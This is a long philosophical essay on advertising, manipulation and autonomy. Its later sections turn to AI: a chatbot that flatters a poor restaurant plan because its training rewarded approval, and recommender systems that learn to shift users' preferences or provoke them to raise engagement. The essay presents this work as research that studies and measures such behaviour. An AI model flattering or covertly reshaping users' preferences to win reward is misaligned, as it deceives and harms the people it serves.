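Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replied that people also have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated by others without their knowledge and for no good reason. By persuasive advertising he meant subliminal messages, endless repetition, and images that link a product to unconscious desires, such as those for power or sex. He had no such objection to an advertisement that tells people about a clothes sale. He argued that any desire that comes purely from persuasive advertising conflicts with the desire not to be manipulated, so it fails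 Frankfurt's test. Repeat purchases are little evidence that the desire is the customer's own, because she has no reason to question it if she doesn't know where it came from.

Crisp found a weakness in Arrington's argument, under which people can approve of a desire while knowing nothing about how they got it. Crisp also suggests that when people say they don't mind manipulation, this may itself be a sign of how deeply others have manipulated them. That could be true of some people, but it weakens his own argument because almost nothing could then count as evidence against it.

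The answer also depends on what counts as a good reason. Crisp finds it acceptable for actors to manipulate an audience's feelings because the audience wants them to. Arrington describes a similar case for advertising made by Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School. Levitt argued that people who buy cosmetics want hope and adventure as well as lotions and powders, and would enjoy the products less if advertisements described them literally. Someone who likes feeling glamorous in an expensive perfume may be glad that the commercial made it glamorous.

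### Reasons, choice and control

Arrington and Crisp also disagreed about whether desires that come from advertising are rational. Critics say that buyers often lack the facts. Arrington replied that nobody knows all the facts about a product, and that the only relevant ones bear on what the buyer already wants. He applied this even to puffery, or fanciful exaggeration. Revlon promised that its make-up colour Pongo Peach would be an "adventure in paradise". A woman who buys it may want to feel adventurous, and if it gives her that feeling, she has got what she paid for. If it doesn't, she probably won't buy it again.

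Suppose a woman buys make-up because an advertisement linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp doubted that she could give this as her reason, because it would sound absurd. He thought that an advertisement stating the connection openly would fail, because people would see that make-up can't satisfy the desire. This is a good objection to advertisements that work only when nobody examines them, but it doesn't apply to a customer who knows that the adventure is make-believe and enjoys it.

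Arrington held that people act freely if they have a reason that justifies the act in their own minds. Someone who acts on impulse still acts voluntarily if a good reason to stop would have stopped them. But a man who buys a Mazda sports car knowing that his family will go hungry is acting under compulsion, and television may have helped cause that compulsion. He would not be under compulsion if he felt the same urge and resisted it. Arrington concluded that advertising sometimes takes away free choice but usually doesn't.

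Crisp objected to Arrington's account on the ground that people can invent a reason for almost anything. He imagined an evil genius who uses electrodes in a man's brain to make him dance a jig. The man says he is dancing because he enjoys it. On Arrington's account he is acting freely, which is plainly wrong. Crisp thought that a real choice involves weighing reasons, and that persuasive advertising makes a decision impossible.

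Their definitions of control differ in a similar way. According to Arrington, one person controls another only if three conditions hold:

- He intends her to act in a certain way.
- His intention causes her to act in that way.
- He intends to make sure that everything necessary for the act is in place.

A brainwasher meets all three conditions, but a teacher doesn't, because what students learn also depends on their own interests. Arrington thought advertisers are more like teachers, since they rely on desires people already have, such as a desire for youth or power.

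Crisp used the evil genius example again to show that this definition is too narrow. If the electrodes work by linking the jig to the man's existing desire for power, the genius has not supplied everything necessary for the dance, but he is obviously still in control. Crisp proposed instead that one person controls another by causing her to act for reasons she could not accept as good. A student can learn how her education gave her a belief and still hold it, but a victim of brainwashing could not accept the explanation and keep the belief.

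Crisp's definition is better, but it doesn't show that ordinary commercials control people. Both philosophers used the story of a New Jersey cinema said to have sold more ice cream by flashing hidden messages, apparently a version of the experiment that James Vicary made up. Evaluative conditioning seems to work mainly on people who notice the pairing, even if they don't realise its effect. Most people who see a commercial don't buy the product, so it can't have removed their ability to decide. Sales figures can't show whether the few who do buy because of the commercial weighed any reasons.

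Crisp also considered whether losing some autonomy might be worth it. Phillip Nelson held that heavily advertised products tend to be good, which implies that even careless buyers do well. Crisp replied that customers who don't judge a product on its merits will keep buying it even if it is bad, so companies can profitably advertise bad products. He added that people value making their own decisions, and would refuse to let a stranger run their lives even if he could prove he would do it better. This is convincing about a whole life but less so about washing powder, which many people would happily let someone else choose.

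### Accepting how a desire was formed

Frankfurt's test has a problem that neither Arrington nor Crisp fully solves. Someone who can create a desire may also be able to create approval of it. A cult leader might make a follower want to move into the cult's compound and also make her glad that she wants to. Richard Lippke similarly argued in 1989 that if advertising persuades people that buying things will make them happy, they will naturally approve of their desires to buy particular things.

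In 1991 the philosopher John Christman suggested judging a desire by its history. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, applies his account to advertising. A desire is a person's own if it meets three conditions:

- She did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
- Her lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
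- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The conditions don't require perfect rationality, so most adults can meet them. Aylsworth thinks young children probably can't, so their going along with an advertiser's methods doesn't make those methods acceptable.

This test permits some manipulation. Aylsworth describes a smoker, Samantha, who has tried everything else and asks a hypnotist to help her quit. If he succeeds by using one of her unconscious fears, he has bypassed her reasoning, but she may be perfectly happy with that, and it would be odd to say he had made her less autonomous. American tobacco companies relied on the opposite principle when they fought graphic warnings on cigarette packets in court. The judges objected that the pictures aimed to provoke an emotional response and not simply to inform people. By that standard, public health campaigns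 would often be as objectionable as cigarette advertising.

Aylsworth writes that he would be glad if advertising made him want a healthy diet more, even by using associations. Suppose a man asks a website for help in eating better, and it shows him advertisements in which attractive people eat vegetables. He starts to crave salad. The craving is his own if he would have accepted this method after finding out about it, but not if he would have found it creepy. Aylsworth says that the man's wish to diet has to pass the same test, since years of pictures of unrealistic bodies may have given him that wish, and he might reject it once he realised this.

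He contrasts this kind of case with that of Maya, an imaginary woman who gets all her news from social media. The sites have a detailed psychological profile of her and show her stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears. She buys several products she doesn't need and can give a reason for each. If she is content with her purchases, they pass Arrington's test. They fail Aylsworth's test because she would have resisted if she had seen what the sites were doing.

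Aylsworth and Crisp differ less than these examples suggest. Crisp objected only to manipulation for no good reason, and Aylsworth acknowledges that this leaves room for a case like Samantha's. Aylsworth mainly adds that a good reason is one the person herself would accept after thinking about how the desire developed.

It can be hard to know what someone would have accepted. A researcher might tell people afterwards that an advertiser had steered them, as Salvi and his colleagues did with their book buyers, and see whether they still want the product. But a reader can resent the steering and still keep the book. Crisp made the same point about cinemagoers, who would probably still crave ice cream after learning about the hidden messages but be angry with the management. Still wanting something is therefore poor evidence that a person accepts how the desire was created.

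Aylsworth believes that the vast majority of manipulative advertising fails his test, since people don't usually want someone to plant desires in them for profit. He is probably right about advertisements that exploit fear, but he may be too confident about the rest. People know that companies advertise to make money, and plenty of them still enjoy the advertisements or accept them in exchange for free television. Surveys and experiments could test whether they would accept the methods as well, but he offers neither.

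### Marcuse's false needs

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse made a much broader criticism in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He called needs false if powerful interests impose them on people and they perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He thought most people's needs to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend were false in this sense. Satisfying a false need might make someone very happy, but the happiness could keep her from noticing what was wrong with her society.

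Marcuse agreed that society shapes every need beyond the biological ones, but he called some of these needs false because of what they do and because the people who have them don't control how they develop. Hayek's reply to Galbraith therefore doesn't answer him. Frankfurt's test doesn't either, because Marcuse argued that however strongly someone identifies with a false need, it remains the product of a society that benefits from keeping her as she is.

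The argument is strongest when it starts from the idea that a person's approval of her way of life counts for little if she has never been able to imagine another. Suppose a man works long hours to pay for a large car and a house far from his job, and he likes both. His neighbours live the same way, his employer offers no shorter week, and the television he watches shows people with better cars. He can choose between many brands, but not between more goods and more free time. His satisfaction shows that he prefers this life to the alternatives he knows, but not that he would have chosen it if he had known others and they had been available.

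One objection to separating true needs from false ones is that somebody has to decide which are true. An anthology from the Mises Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, raises this against Galbraith, arguing that if people's own wants don't show what they need, politicians will decide for them. Marcuse had already accepted that no tribunal could claim such authority. He thought individuals must decide for themselves in the end, but that their answers count only once they are free from indoctrination.

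This view protects people from a committee that would choose their needs, but someone still has to decide when a contented person is free enough for her answer to count. A critic could dismiss every answer he dislikes as a product of indoctrination. Arrington complained that theories of this kind depend on unproven and perhaps unprovable ideas about human nature.

Philosophers have had the same trouble with more moderate versions of the argument. In 2001 Andrew Sneddon argued that advertising makes it harder for people to imagine any life not centred on consumption. Anne Cunningham replied in 2003 that his standard would deny autonomy to almost anyone with a settled outlook, including a committed Catholic. Aylsworth thinks this may misrepresent Sneddon, who was concerned with people's ability to question their way of life and did not require them to do so constantly. On this reading, a Catholic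 who could seriously consider leaving the Church would meet Sneddon's standard.

People can act on Marcuse's argument without setting up a tribunal to judge needs. They can make other ways of living easier to see and to choose, for example by offering workers a shorter week at lower pay and counting how many take it. They can also look for cases in which people's own answers show that a need depends on their circumstances. One example is the American students who would have paid for everyone at their university to leave TikTok, but not to leave alone. They could say this as soon as an economist asked them, though most outsiders would have taken their daily use as a sign that they were satisfied. Marcuse would have expected them to find the question much harder to answer.

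## When influence on attention and choice counts as manipulation

Someone can manipulate a person into a desire that is still her own, as the hypnotist did with the smoker who wanted to quit. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of manipulation, and it is easiest to see where they differ by applying them to the same three cases:

- A charity shows a photograph of a hungry child, with sad music, and asks for $20. The child is real and the money would help.
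- An endlessly scrolling feed shows a woman the posts she is most likely to react to. She stays an hour longer than she meant to.
- A man shows a chatbot his plan for a restaurant. The plan is poor, but the chatbot calls it brilliant, because its training rewarded replies that users liked.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuading a customer means openly offering her reasons or incentives, while coercing her means leaving her only one acceptable option. In both cases she knows what is going on and makes the decision herself, whereas a manipulator interferes with her decision without her realising it.

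In one example, a martini lover ought not to drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in. They have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing. If other friends instead secretly arrange for her to come across articles about how fattening alcohol is, and she stays sober, they have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she made the better choice.

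By this standard the charity is not manipulating donors, since anyone can tell that the photograph is there to arouse pity. Donors don't need to know the psychology behind it. Susser and colleagues say the same of graphic warnings on cigarette packets, because smokers correctly assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce them so that smokers would drink instead.

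Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which makes it harder to stop working. Susser and colleagues don't consider this clearly manipulative, because drivers probably understand what is happening. Endless scrolling in a feed is just as easy to see, so it isn't clearly manipulative either. But the feed's ranking can be a hidden influence. A user may assume that the top post is the most important one when the software put it there because she is likely to argue with it.

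The chatbot's flattery is hidden too, since it works only if the man takes it for an honest opinion. But Susser and colleagues also require someone to have intended the influence to be hidden. This is awkward for an account written with software in mind, because the same reply would count as manipulation if the company had planned the flattery, but not if the company wanted helpful answers and got flattery by accident.

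Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can manipulate one another openly. He borrows the example of Janice, whose father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues reply that someone in her position either couldn't resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits well, and most people would call the father manipulative.

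Klenk also describes Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she sees them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. This example is less convincing because an advertisement can prompt someone to reconsider a decision without manipulating her.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as a customer spots it. He fears that governments would then teach the public to spot tricks and leave the salesmen alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by separately defining manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. Under that definition, a regulator could act against the salesman even if every customer saw through him.

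### Too little reflection

In an earlier book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. The feed is a clear case because nothing in it prompts the woman to consider whether to continue. The chatbot's praise likewise gives the man a reason to stop thinking about his plan. The charity's photograph is at least partly manipulative unless the advertisement also explains what the money will do.

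Sunstein's definition doesn't require anything to be hidden, so it can cover Janice's father. But it also seems to cover a passer-by who shouts at a stranger to jump out of the way of a bus. Klenk objects that people often have good reasons for unreflective reactions. Sunstein could answer that a shout engages the stranger's reflection sufficiently in an emergency, but then people have to decide what is acceptable before deciding what is manipulative.

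Susser and colleagues find a related problem with Sunstein's definition. Sunstein thinks it may be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. But if doing so is right, the influence presumably engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as it needed to, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein accepts that there may be no single definition that covers every case. He still wants to define manipulation before judging whether it is wrong, because a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient whose health is at risk. Cohen (2025) also argues that manipulation is not inherently bad.

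### Mistaken beliefs, desires and feelings

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator moves a lever away from its ideal setting. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation, including flattery, nagging and emotional blackmail, induces mistakes.

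This account handles the chatbot best, because the man now believes something false about his restaurant. It also gives a sensible answer about the charity. Pity is a fitting response to a hungry child, so the photograph is not manipulative, but it would be if the charity used it to make viewers feel guilty about a famine they had no part in.

The feed is harder to judge. The woman may not believe anything false, and whether her desire to keep scrolling is a mistake depends on what she has reason to do with her evening. If she had set herself a time limit, that would be some evidence that the desire was a mistake.

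On Noggle's account, the friends who planted articles about alcohol did not manipulate the martini lover, because they made her beliefs more accurate. This is odd, since she would probably feel manipulated if she found out. The 1996 version also uses the manipulator's own ideals for belief, desire and emotion as the standard, so a cult leader who sincerely thought that his followers ought to be terrified would not be manipulating them by frightening them. Anne Barnhill avoids this problem by using the target's own interests as the standard, but then somebody has to say what those interests are.

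### Indifference to a person's reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show them any reasons they have for doing so. A car salesman who would use the truth, a lie or a sad song, depending on which sold the most cars, is manipulating his customers even when he tells the truth.

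Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this "indifference" instead of carelessness and no longer requires an intention, only that the influence has a function, such as keeping people watching. He applies this to YouTube's "watch next" software, which selects videos for how well they hold viewers, not for whether they show viewers a reason to watch. The chatbot also counts as manipulative if its training rewarded only approval.

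Whether the charity is manipulating donors depends on why it chose the photograph. It is not manipulating them if it wanted them to understand how hungry the children are, but it probably is if it tested 20 photographs and kept whichever raised the most money. Two charities could therefore run the same advertisement, with only one of them manipulating donors.

Klenk's account fits software better than the others do, but it covers too much. A music service that reliably finds songs a listener loves would be manipulating her, because it works from predictions and doesn't try to show her why a song is good. Most headlines chosen by A/B testing would also count as manipulation. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children in his sense, and he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He also acknowledges the danger of applying the word too broadly to AI systems. A regulator who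 adopted his definition would still need another way to decide which manipulation to forbid.

| Account | Charity advertisement | Endless feed | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Only the ranking, if users don't understand it | Only if someone meant to hide the flattery |
| Too little reflection | Partly, unless it also informs donors | Manipulative | Manipulative |
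| Induced mistakes | Not manipulative if pity is fitting | Only if she has no good reason to keep scrolling | Manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if any effective picture would have done | Manipulative | Manipulative |

### Four marks for AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask how software could manipulate people without its designers wanting it to. They don't settle on one definition. They describe four marks that a definition might use:

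- Incentive: influencing people in some way earns the system more reward during training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if its actions can affect its reward by changing that person. In the restaurant case, the praise puts the man in a good mood, which leads him to give a high rating. But a system may never learn to exploit such an incentive, and a system that acts at random could behave manipulatively without any incentive to do so.

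Judging whether influence harmed someone requires comparing how they are with how they would have been without it, and the right comparison is often disputable. A woman's feed might have made her angrier about politics than she would have been otherwise, but "otherwise" could mean with a chronological feed, a rival company's feed or no feed at all. She might also have grown angrier anyway. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but by that definition, software that orders maths exercises to help a pupil learn would be manipulating the pupil.

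Intent is the hardest mark of manipulation to apply to a trained model. The chatbot may have called the plan brilliant because it learned from books and websites in which people flatter each other. Training may also have made the chatbot flatter more often because the people who rated its answers liked flattery. Or the chatbot may in some sense have worked out that praise would please this man. Only the last looks like planning, but the reply is the same in all three cases.

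Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. The chatbot clearly had alternatives, but engineers can't easily check what it foresaw. A language model stores what it has learned in a huge set of numbers, with no separate list of its goals or expectations. It may not even use the same concepts as people do, such as a user's beliefs and preferences.

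Researchers can also change the effect of an action and see whether the system adapts. Suppose they tell the chatbot that a user distrusts praise, and it begins to criticise his good ideas as harshly as his bad ones. That would suggest it is pursuing his approval. The test isn't conclusive, though, because the chatbot might instead be imitating how people talk to someone like him.

Leaving intent out causes a different problem. A system that tries random actions during training may once do something covert and harmful that happens to earn a reward, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. Intent also matters in law because the EU's AI Act prohibits "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets that word using the same definition of intent, which does not require software to reason as a human does.

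Some definitions of manipulation don't require intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. This definition works well in experiments, where researchers can give a chatbot a secret objective. It is harder to apply to the restaurant case because nobody gave that chatbot a secret objective.

### The control argument

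Critics of social media often say that its design takes attention out of people's control, whether or not it deceives them. The philosopher James Williams wrote in 2018 that people "lose control over" their attention. Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro quote the comedian Esther Povitsky, who says that she opens a book, blacks out and finds herself on Instagram. White thinks that critics rarely state this argument in full, and sets it out as follows:

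1. Things in a person's surroundings can automatically capture her attention.
2. She cannot prevent this from happening.
3. The persuasive design of feeds, targeted advertising and similar technology captures, and so controls, attention in this way.
4. A sustained loss of control over attention is harmful.
5. So this technology is harmful because it reliably and frequently makes people lose control of their attention.

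White criticizes the argument for relying on an outdated division between voluntary attention, which follows a person's goals, and attention captured by something bright or sudden. Psychologists have found that much attention fits neither description. What people notice also depends on their mood, motives and past rewards. A buzzing phone distracts its owner more than a buzzing fridge does, partly because she has learned what to expect from the phone.

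This shows that the phone's design doesn't determine on its own what she looks at, but she may still be unable to stop herself from looking. A habit can be as hard to resist as a loud noise, and the company may have helped create her habit.

White's other objection draws on Tim Hwang's evidence that much targeted advertising fails. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of viewers clicked on them, but the rate is now below 1%. In a 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online advertisements had little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40.

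These figures are good evidence that advertisements don't control what people buy, but they are much weaker evidence about the influence of feeds. A woman can spend an hour on Instagram and ignore every advertisement, but that doesn't show she could easily have stopped scrolling.

The experiment in which people set their own time limits on social media is better evidence. They cut their use, so they had not lost control altogether, but they would not have needed limits if stopping had been easy. The control argument is too strong as White states it, but neither of White's objections refutes the weaker claim that some designs make self-control harder than people want it to be.

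### When a number replaces a value

White's alternative draws on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. People start with rich and rather vague values, such as health or friendship. An app offers them a simple number, such as steps walked or followers gained. They come to think in terms of the number instead, and their lives get worse. For example, someone who joins Twitter to make friends may end up caring mainly about how many people repost her jokes.

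If this continues, it can lead to what Nguyen calls value collapse. People pay attention to what they value, so a woman who cares about reposts may take little interest in a long exchange with one stranger, even though it might remind her why she joined. She can still pay attention to it but no longer wants to. White thinks this explains how feeds can harm people without controlling them.

People who cheat on exercise apps seem to fit the theory. Some raise their step count without exercising, which makes little sense if they want to be healthy. But a step counter can also get an inactive person walking, and White accepts that value capture is not always harmful.

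White's main experimental evidence is a 2011 study by Brian Anderson and colleagues, in which people learned to associate a colour with winning money. The colour was irrelevant to a later task, but it still slowed them down. This shows that rewards can train attention, but not that anyone's values changed, and White admits that the study may not distinguish value from reward. The experiment also gives some support to the control argument, because the colour distracted people who were trying to do something else.

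A better test would hide like counts from a random group of new users and ask everyone what they want from the app, both at the start and a year later. If Nguyen is right, people who could see the counts should come to care more about likes and less about friends. Meta's settlement with the American states won't isolate the effect, because it hides like counts from all users under 18 at once, along with several other changes.

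White extends the idea to advertising. A Nike advertisement may not sell shoes to the boy who sees it, but a long campaign could convince everyone at his school that Nikes are cool. If he wants to be cool, he then has a real reason to buy a pair. This is a plausible way for advertising to shape desires even if most advertisements fail to sell anything directly. But White offers no evidence that the campaign would make the shoes cool, and popular pupils might have started wearing them anyway.

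### Power over many people

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, two philosophers whose work White draws on, agree that targeted advertising rarely does much to any one person. They find it hard to get upset about somebody who spends slightly more than she can afford. They worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, which is unlikely to change what any one person does but can noticeably change what a large group does. If a message sways one voter in 500, hardly anyone who sees it has much to complain about, but a company that shows it to 10 million people changes 20,000 votes.

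Benn and Lazar think the main wrong is the concentration of so much power in a few hands. A 2012 experiment that Sunstein describes illustrates this well. Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves. The people whose posts appeared in those feeds need not have manipulated anyone, since an ordinary user complaining about her day isn't trying to steer her friends. But one team had decided how negative the feeds of hundreds of thousands of people would be.

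Newspaper owners and broadcasters have long had power of this kind, and rival campaigns can cancel each other out. If online influence is as weak as much of the advertising evidence suggests, Benn and Lazar may be exaggerating the danger. They reply that only the companies can measure how strong that influence is. They also argue that people who suspect that their fellow citizens are being controlled will stop debating with them in good faith, even if the suspicion is wrong.

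Their objection makes some obvious remedies less attractive. A law that required platforms to promote accurate news might leave users better informed, but it would also give the platforms or the government more power over what everyone reads.

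## How a recommender system can change the preferences it serves

A company that runs a feed can change what its users want without intending to. The feed's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually works towards a target such as clicks. It can get more clicks by showing a user items that suit her tastes or items that change them. Researchers call such a change in tastes a preference shift.

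### A user who learns to like sensational news

Imagine a news app with only two kinds of item, ordinary and sensational. One user clicks on 50% of ordinary items, however many she sees. At first she clicks on only 30% of sensational items, but each one she sees raises that rate by 5 percentage points, until it reaches 90%.

A system that looks one step ahead shows her an ordinary item, which gets 0.5 clicks on average, rather than a sensational one, which gets 0.3. Her tastes stay the same, so it does this every time and gets an average of 10 clicks from 20 showings. A system that plans all 20 showings together gets more clicks by showing only sensational items. The first 13 bring in 0.30 + 0.35 + … + 0.90 = 7.8 clicks on average, and the other seven bring in 0.9 each, for a total of 14.1.

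The planning system loses half a click over the first four showings and recovers it by the ninth. If it planned fewer than nine showings ahead, it would never choose this schedule. The schedule that gets the most clicks also changes her tastes, though nobody has told the system to change them and it may have no representation of them at all.

By the end, the user clicks on nearly every sensational item. Whether the system has served her well depends on which of her tastes is the judge:

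| Taste used to value the items | 20 ordinary items | 20 sensational items |
|---|---|---|
| The taste she started with | 10 | 6 |
| Her taste at the time of each showing | 10 | 14.1 |
| The taste she has after 20 sensational items | 10 | 18 |

We can't tell from the numbers which row is right. If the app had shown her opera instead of sensational news, the numbers could be exactly the same, and most people would say she had learned to love opera. Aylsworth would want to know whether she would have accepted the way her taste developed, and we can't learn that from a count of clicks.

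### Russell's claim and the first simulations

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He was concerned with recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that aims for the highest total reward over time. Russell argued that such a system may learn to choose items for their long-term influence on a user's interests and beliefs, and not just because they suit her now. He thought this could polarise people politically.

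*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) has since examined when a system will learn to change its users. It calls an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist. The one-step system in the news app is an example. Changing the user would get it more clicks, but it doesn't learn to do this because it optimizes only for the immediate result of each recommendation.

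Krueger and his colleagues found that changing the training method can expose a hidden incentive. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two moves, one of which earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next turn's score by a full point. Programs trained to maximize only the current turn's score took the extra half point, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now gave up the half point and avoided the later loss, although the rewards had not changed.

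The copying method had a similar effect on a simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users to become more interested in the topic of any article they were shown, and less likely to return if they disliked the top article, so the simulation doesn't show how easily real readers change. With the copying method, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers also tried moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

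These results matter even for feeds that predict only immediate reactions. The scoring formula that Twitter published in 2023, for example, predicted a user's reactions to each post. If a company runs several versions of such a feed for months and keeps the one with the best results, it is doing something like the copying step, and it could end up with a version that changes its users' preferences.

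In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) coined the term "user tampering" for when a system manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later. Under the test they proposed, a system is exploiting user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

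The researchers simulated a recommender that recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers designed the simulation so that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more attached to their own, based on studies of social media.

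The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It tested the left-wing user with left-wing and centrist articles, then showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on, and spent the second half giving her left-wing articles, which she now liked more than before. It did the reverse to right-wing users. The centrist user's opinions couldn't change in this simulation, and the recommender showed that user only centrist articles.

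Tampering brought little extra reward. A simple rule that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then stayed with the most successful one, got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training still led to tampering every time they repeated the experiment. But their recommender could learn to provoke the simulated people only because they reacted to provocation so predictably.

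### Measuring and penalising a preference shift

If a company could predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, it could reject the recommender before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. The company first trains a model on records of what people saw and chose, to learn how their preferences tend to develop. It then simulates how the same people's preferences would change under the new recommender and compares the result with changes it considers safe.

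The comparison values each item that a person picks in two ways, once by the preferences she has developed under the recommender and once by the "safe" preferences. The distance between them is

distance = Σ (value under her new preferences − value under her safe preferences)

where Σ means adding up over all the showings. In the news app, if the user's original taste counts as safe, the sensational schedule has a distance of 14.1 − 6 = 8.1. The ordinary schedule has a distance of zero.

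Treating every departure from someone's original taste as a problem would be too strict, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. The researchers therefore added a second standard, the preferences a person would develop if the recommender chose items at random. They call these changes natural, as a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. The system then trains on a combined score:

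score = E(current) + ν₁ × E(original) + ν₂ × E(natural)

Each E is the engagement with the chosen items, valued by the person's current, original or natural preferences. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the original and natural preferences count.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, with all three parts weighted equally. Without the penalty, a long-term recommender scored 7.49 on engagement but −0.08 when its choices were judged by users' original preferences. With the penalty, the score by original preferences rose to 6.21, while engagement fell about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. A one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction as the unpenalised long-term one, but less strongly.

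The weights can decide which schedule scores higher. In the news app, a random recommender would show sensational items half the time, so the user would acquire some taste for them anyway. By that "natural" taste, the sensational schedule is worth about 10.7. With equal weights, its combined score is 30.8, against 30 for the ordinary schedule. Doubling the weight on her original taste puts the ordinary schedule ahead, 40 to 36.8. The formula doesn't set the weights, so someone at the company has to choose them.

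The researchers acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate people. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

### Eight standards and where they fail

The formula counts both a person's old and new preferences, so it avoids choosing between them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, examines whether any standard makes that choice correctly. In the paper, a reward function is a rule that scores each thing an AI system might do for a person, and the rule can change as the person does. Three of the paper's examples show most of the difficulties.

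- Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see them always. The first showing is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth +100, so the system comes out ahead from the third showing.
- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. This case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.
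- A third user clicks on misleading headlines but gradually stops trusting the site. A system that looks one step ahead keeps showing them, while one that looks further ahead stops.

A shorter planning period is only a partial solution, as the misleading headlines show. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the benefit of converting him comes later, but it also leaves out the later harm of losing someone's trust. YouTube looked into longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

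| Standard for judging the system | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Their final preferences | Ignores Bob's original objection completely, so conversion pays even sooner |
| Their original preferences | Pushes Derek into a life he hates, and holds people to views they have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek, and gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences |
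| Their preferences at each moment, with any influence on those preferences forbidden | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Their next reaction only | Rewards misleading headlines |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it may still change the person, as with Derek |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, all of which must favour the system over doing nothing | Rules out almost everything when those preferences conflict, as Bob's do |

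Most recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to using preferences at each moment, because they count each click as it happens. The last standard, the paper's own proposal, would allow a teaching program to change a pupil's interests if the pupil would approve both before and after the change. But it would forbid converting Bob, and also forbid talking him out of a conspiracy theory he already believed, because in each case either his earlier or his later self would object.

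Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes change. The comparison is fair for an assistant that works closely with one person, but it is less reassuring for a feed with hundreds of millions of users, because a friend can notice that someone is miserable while the feed may record only that he keeps clicking.

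### Experiments with YouTube videos

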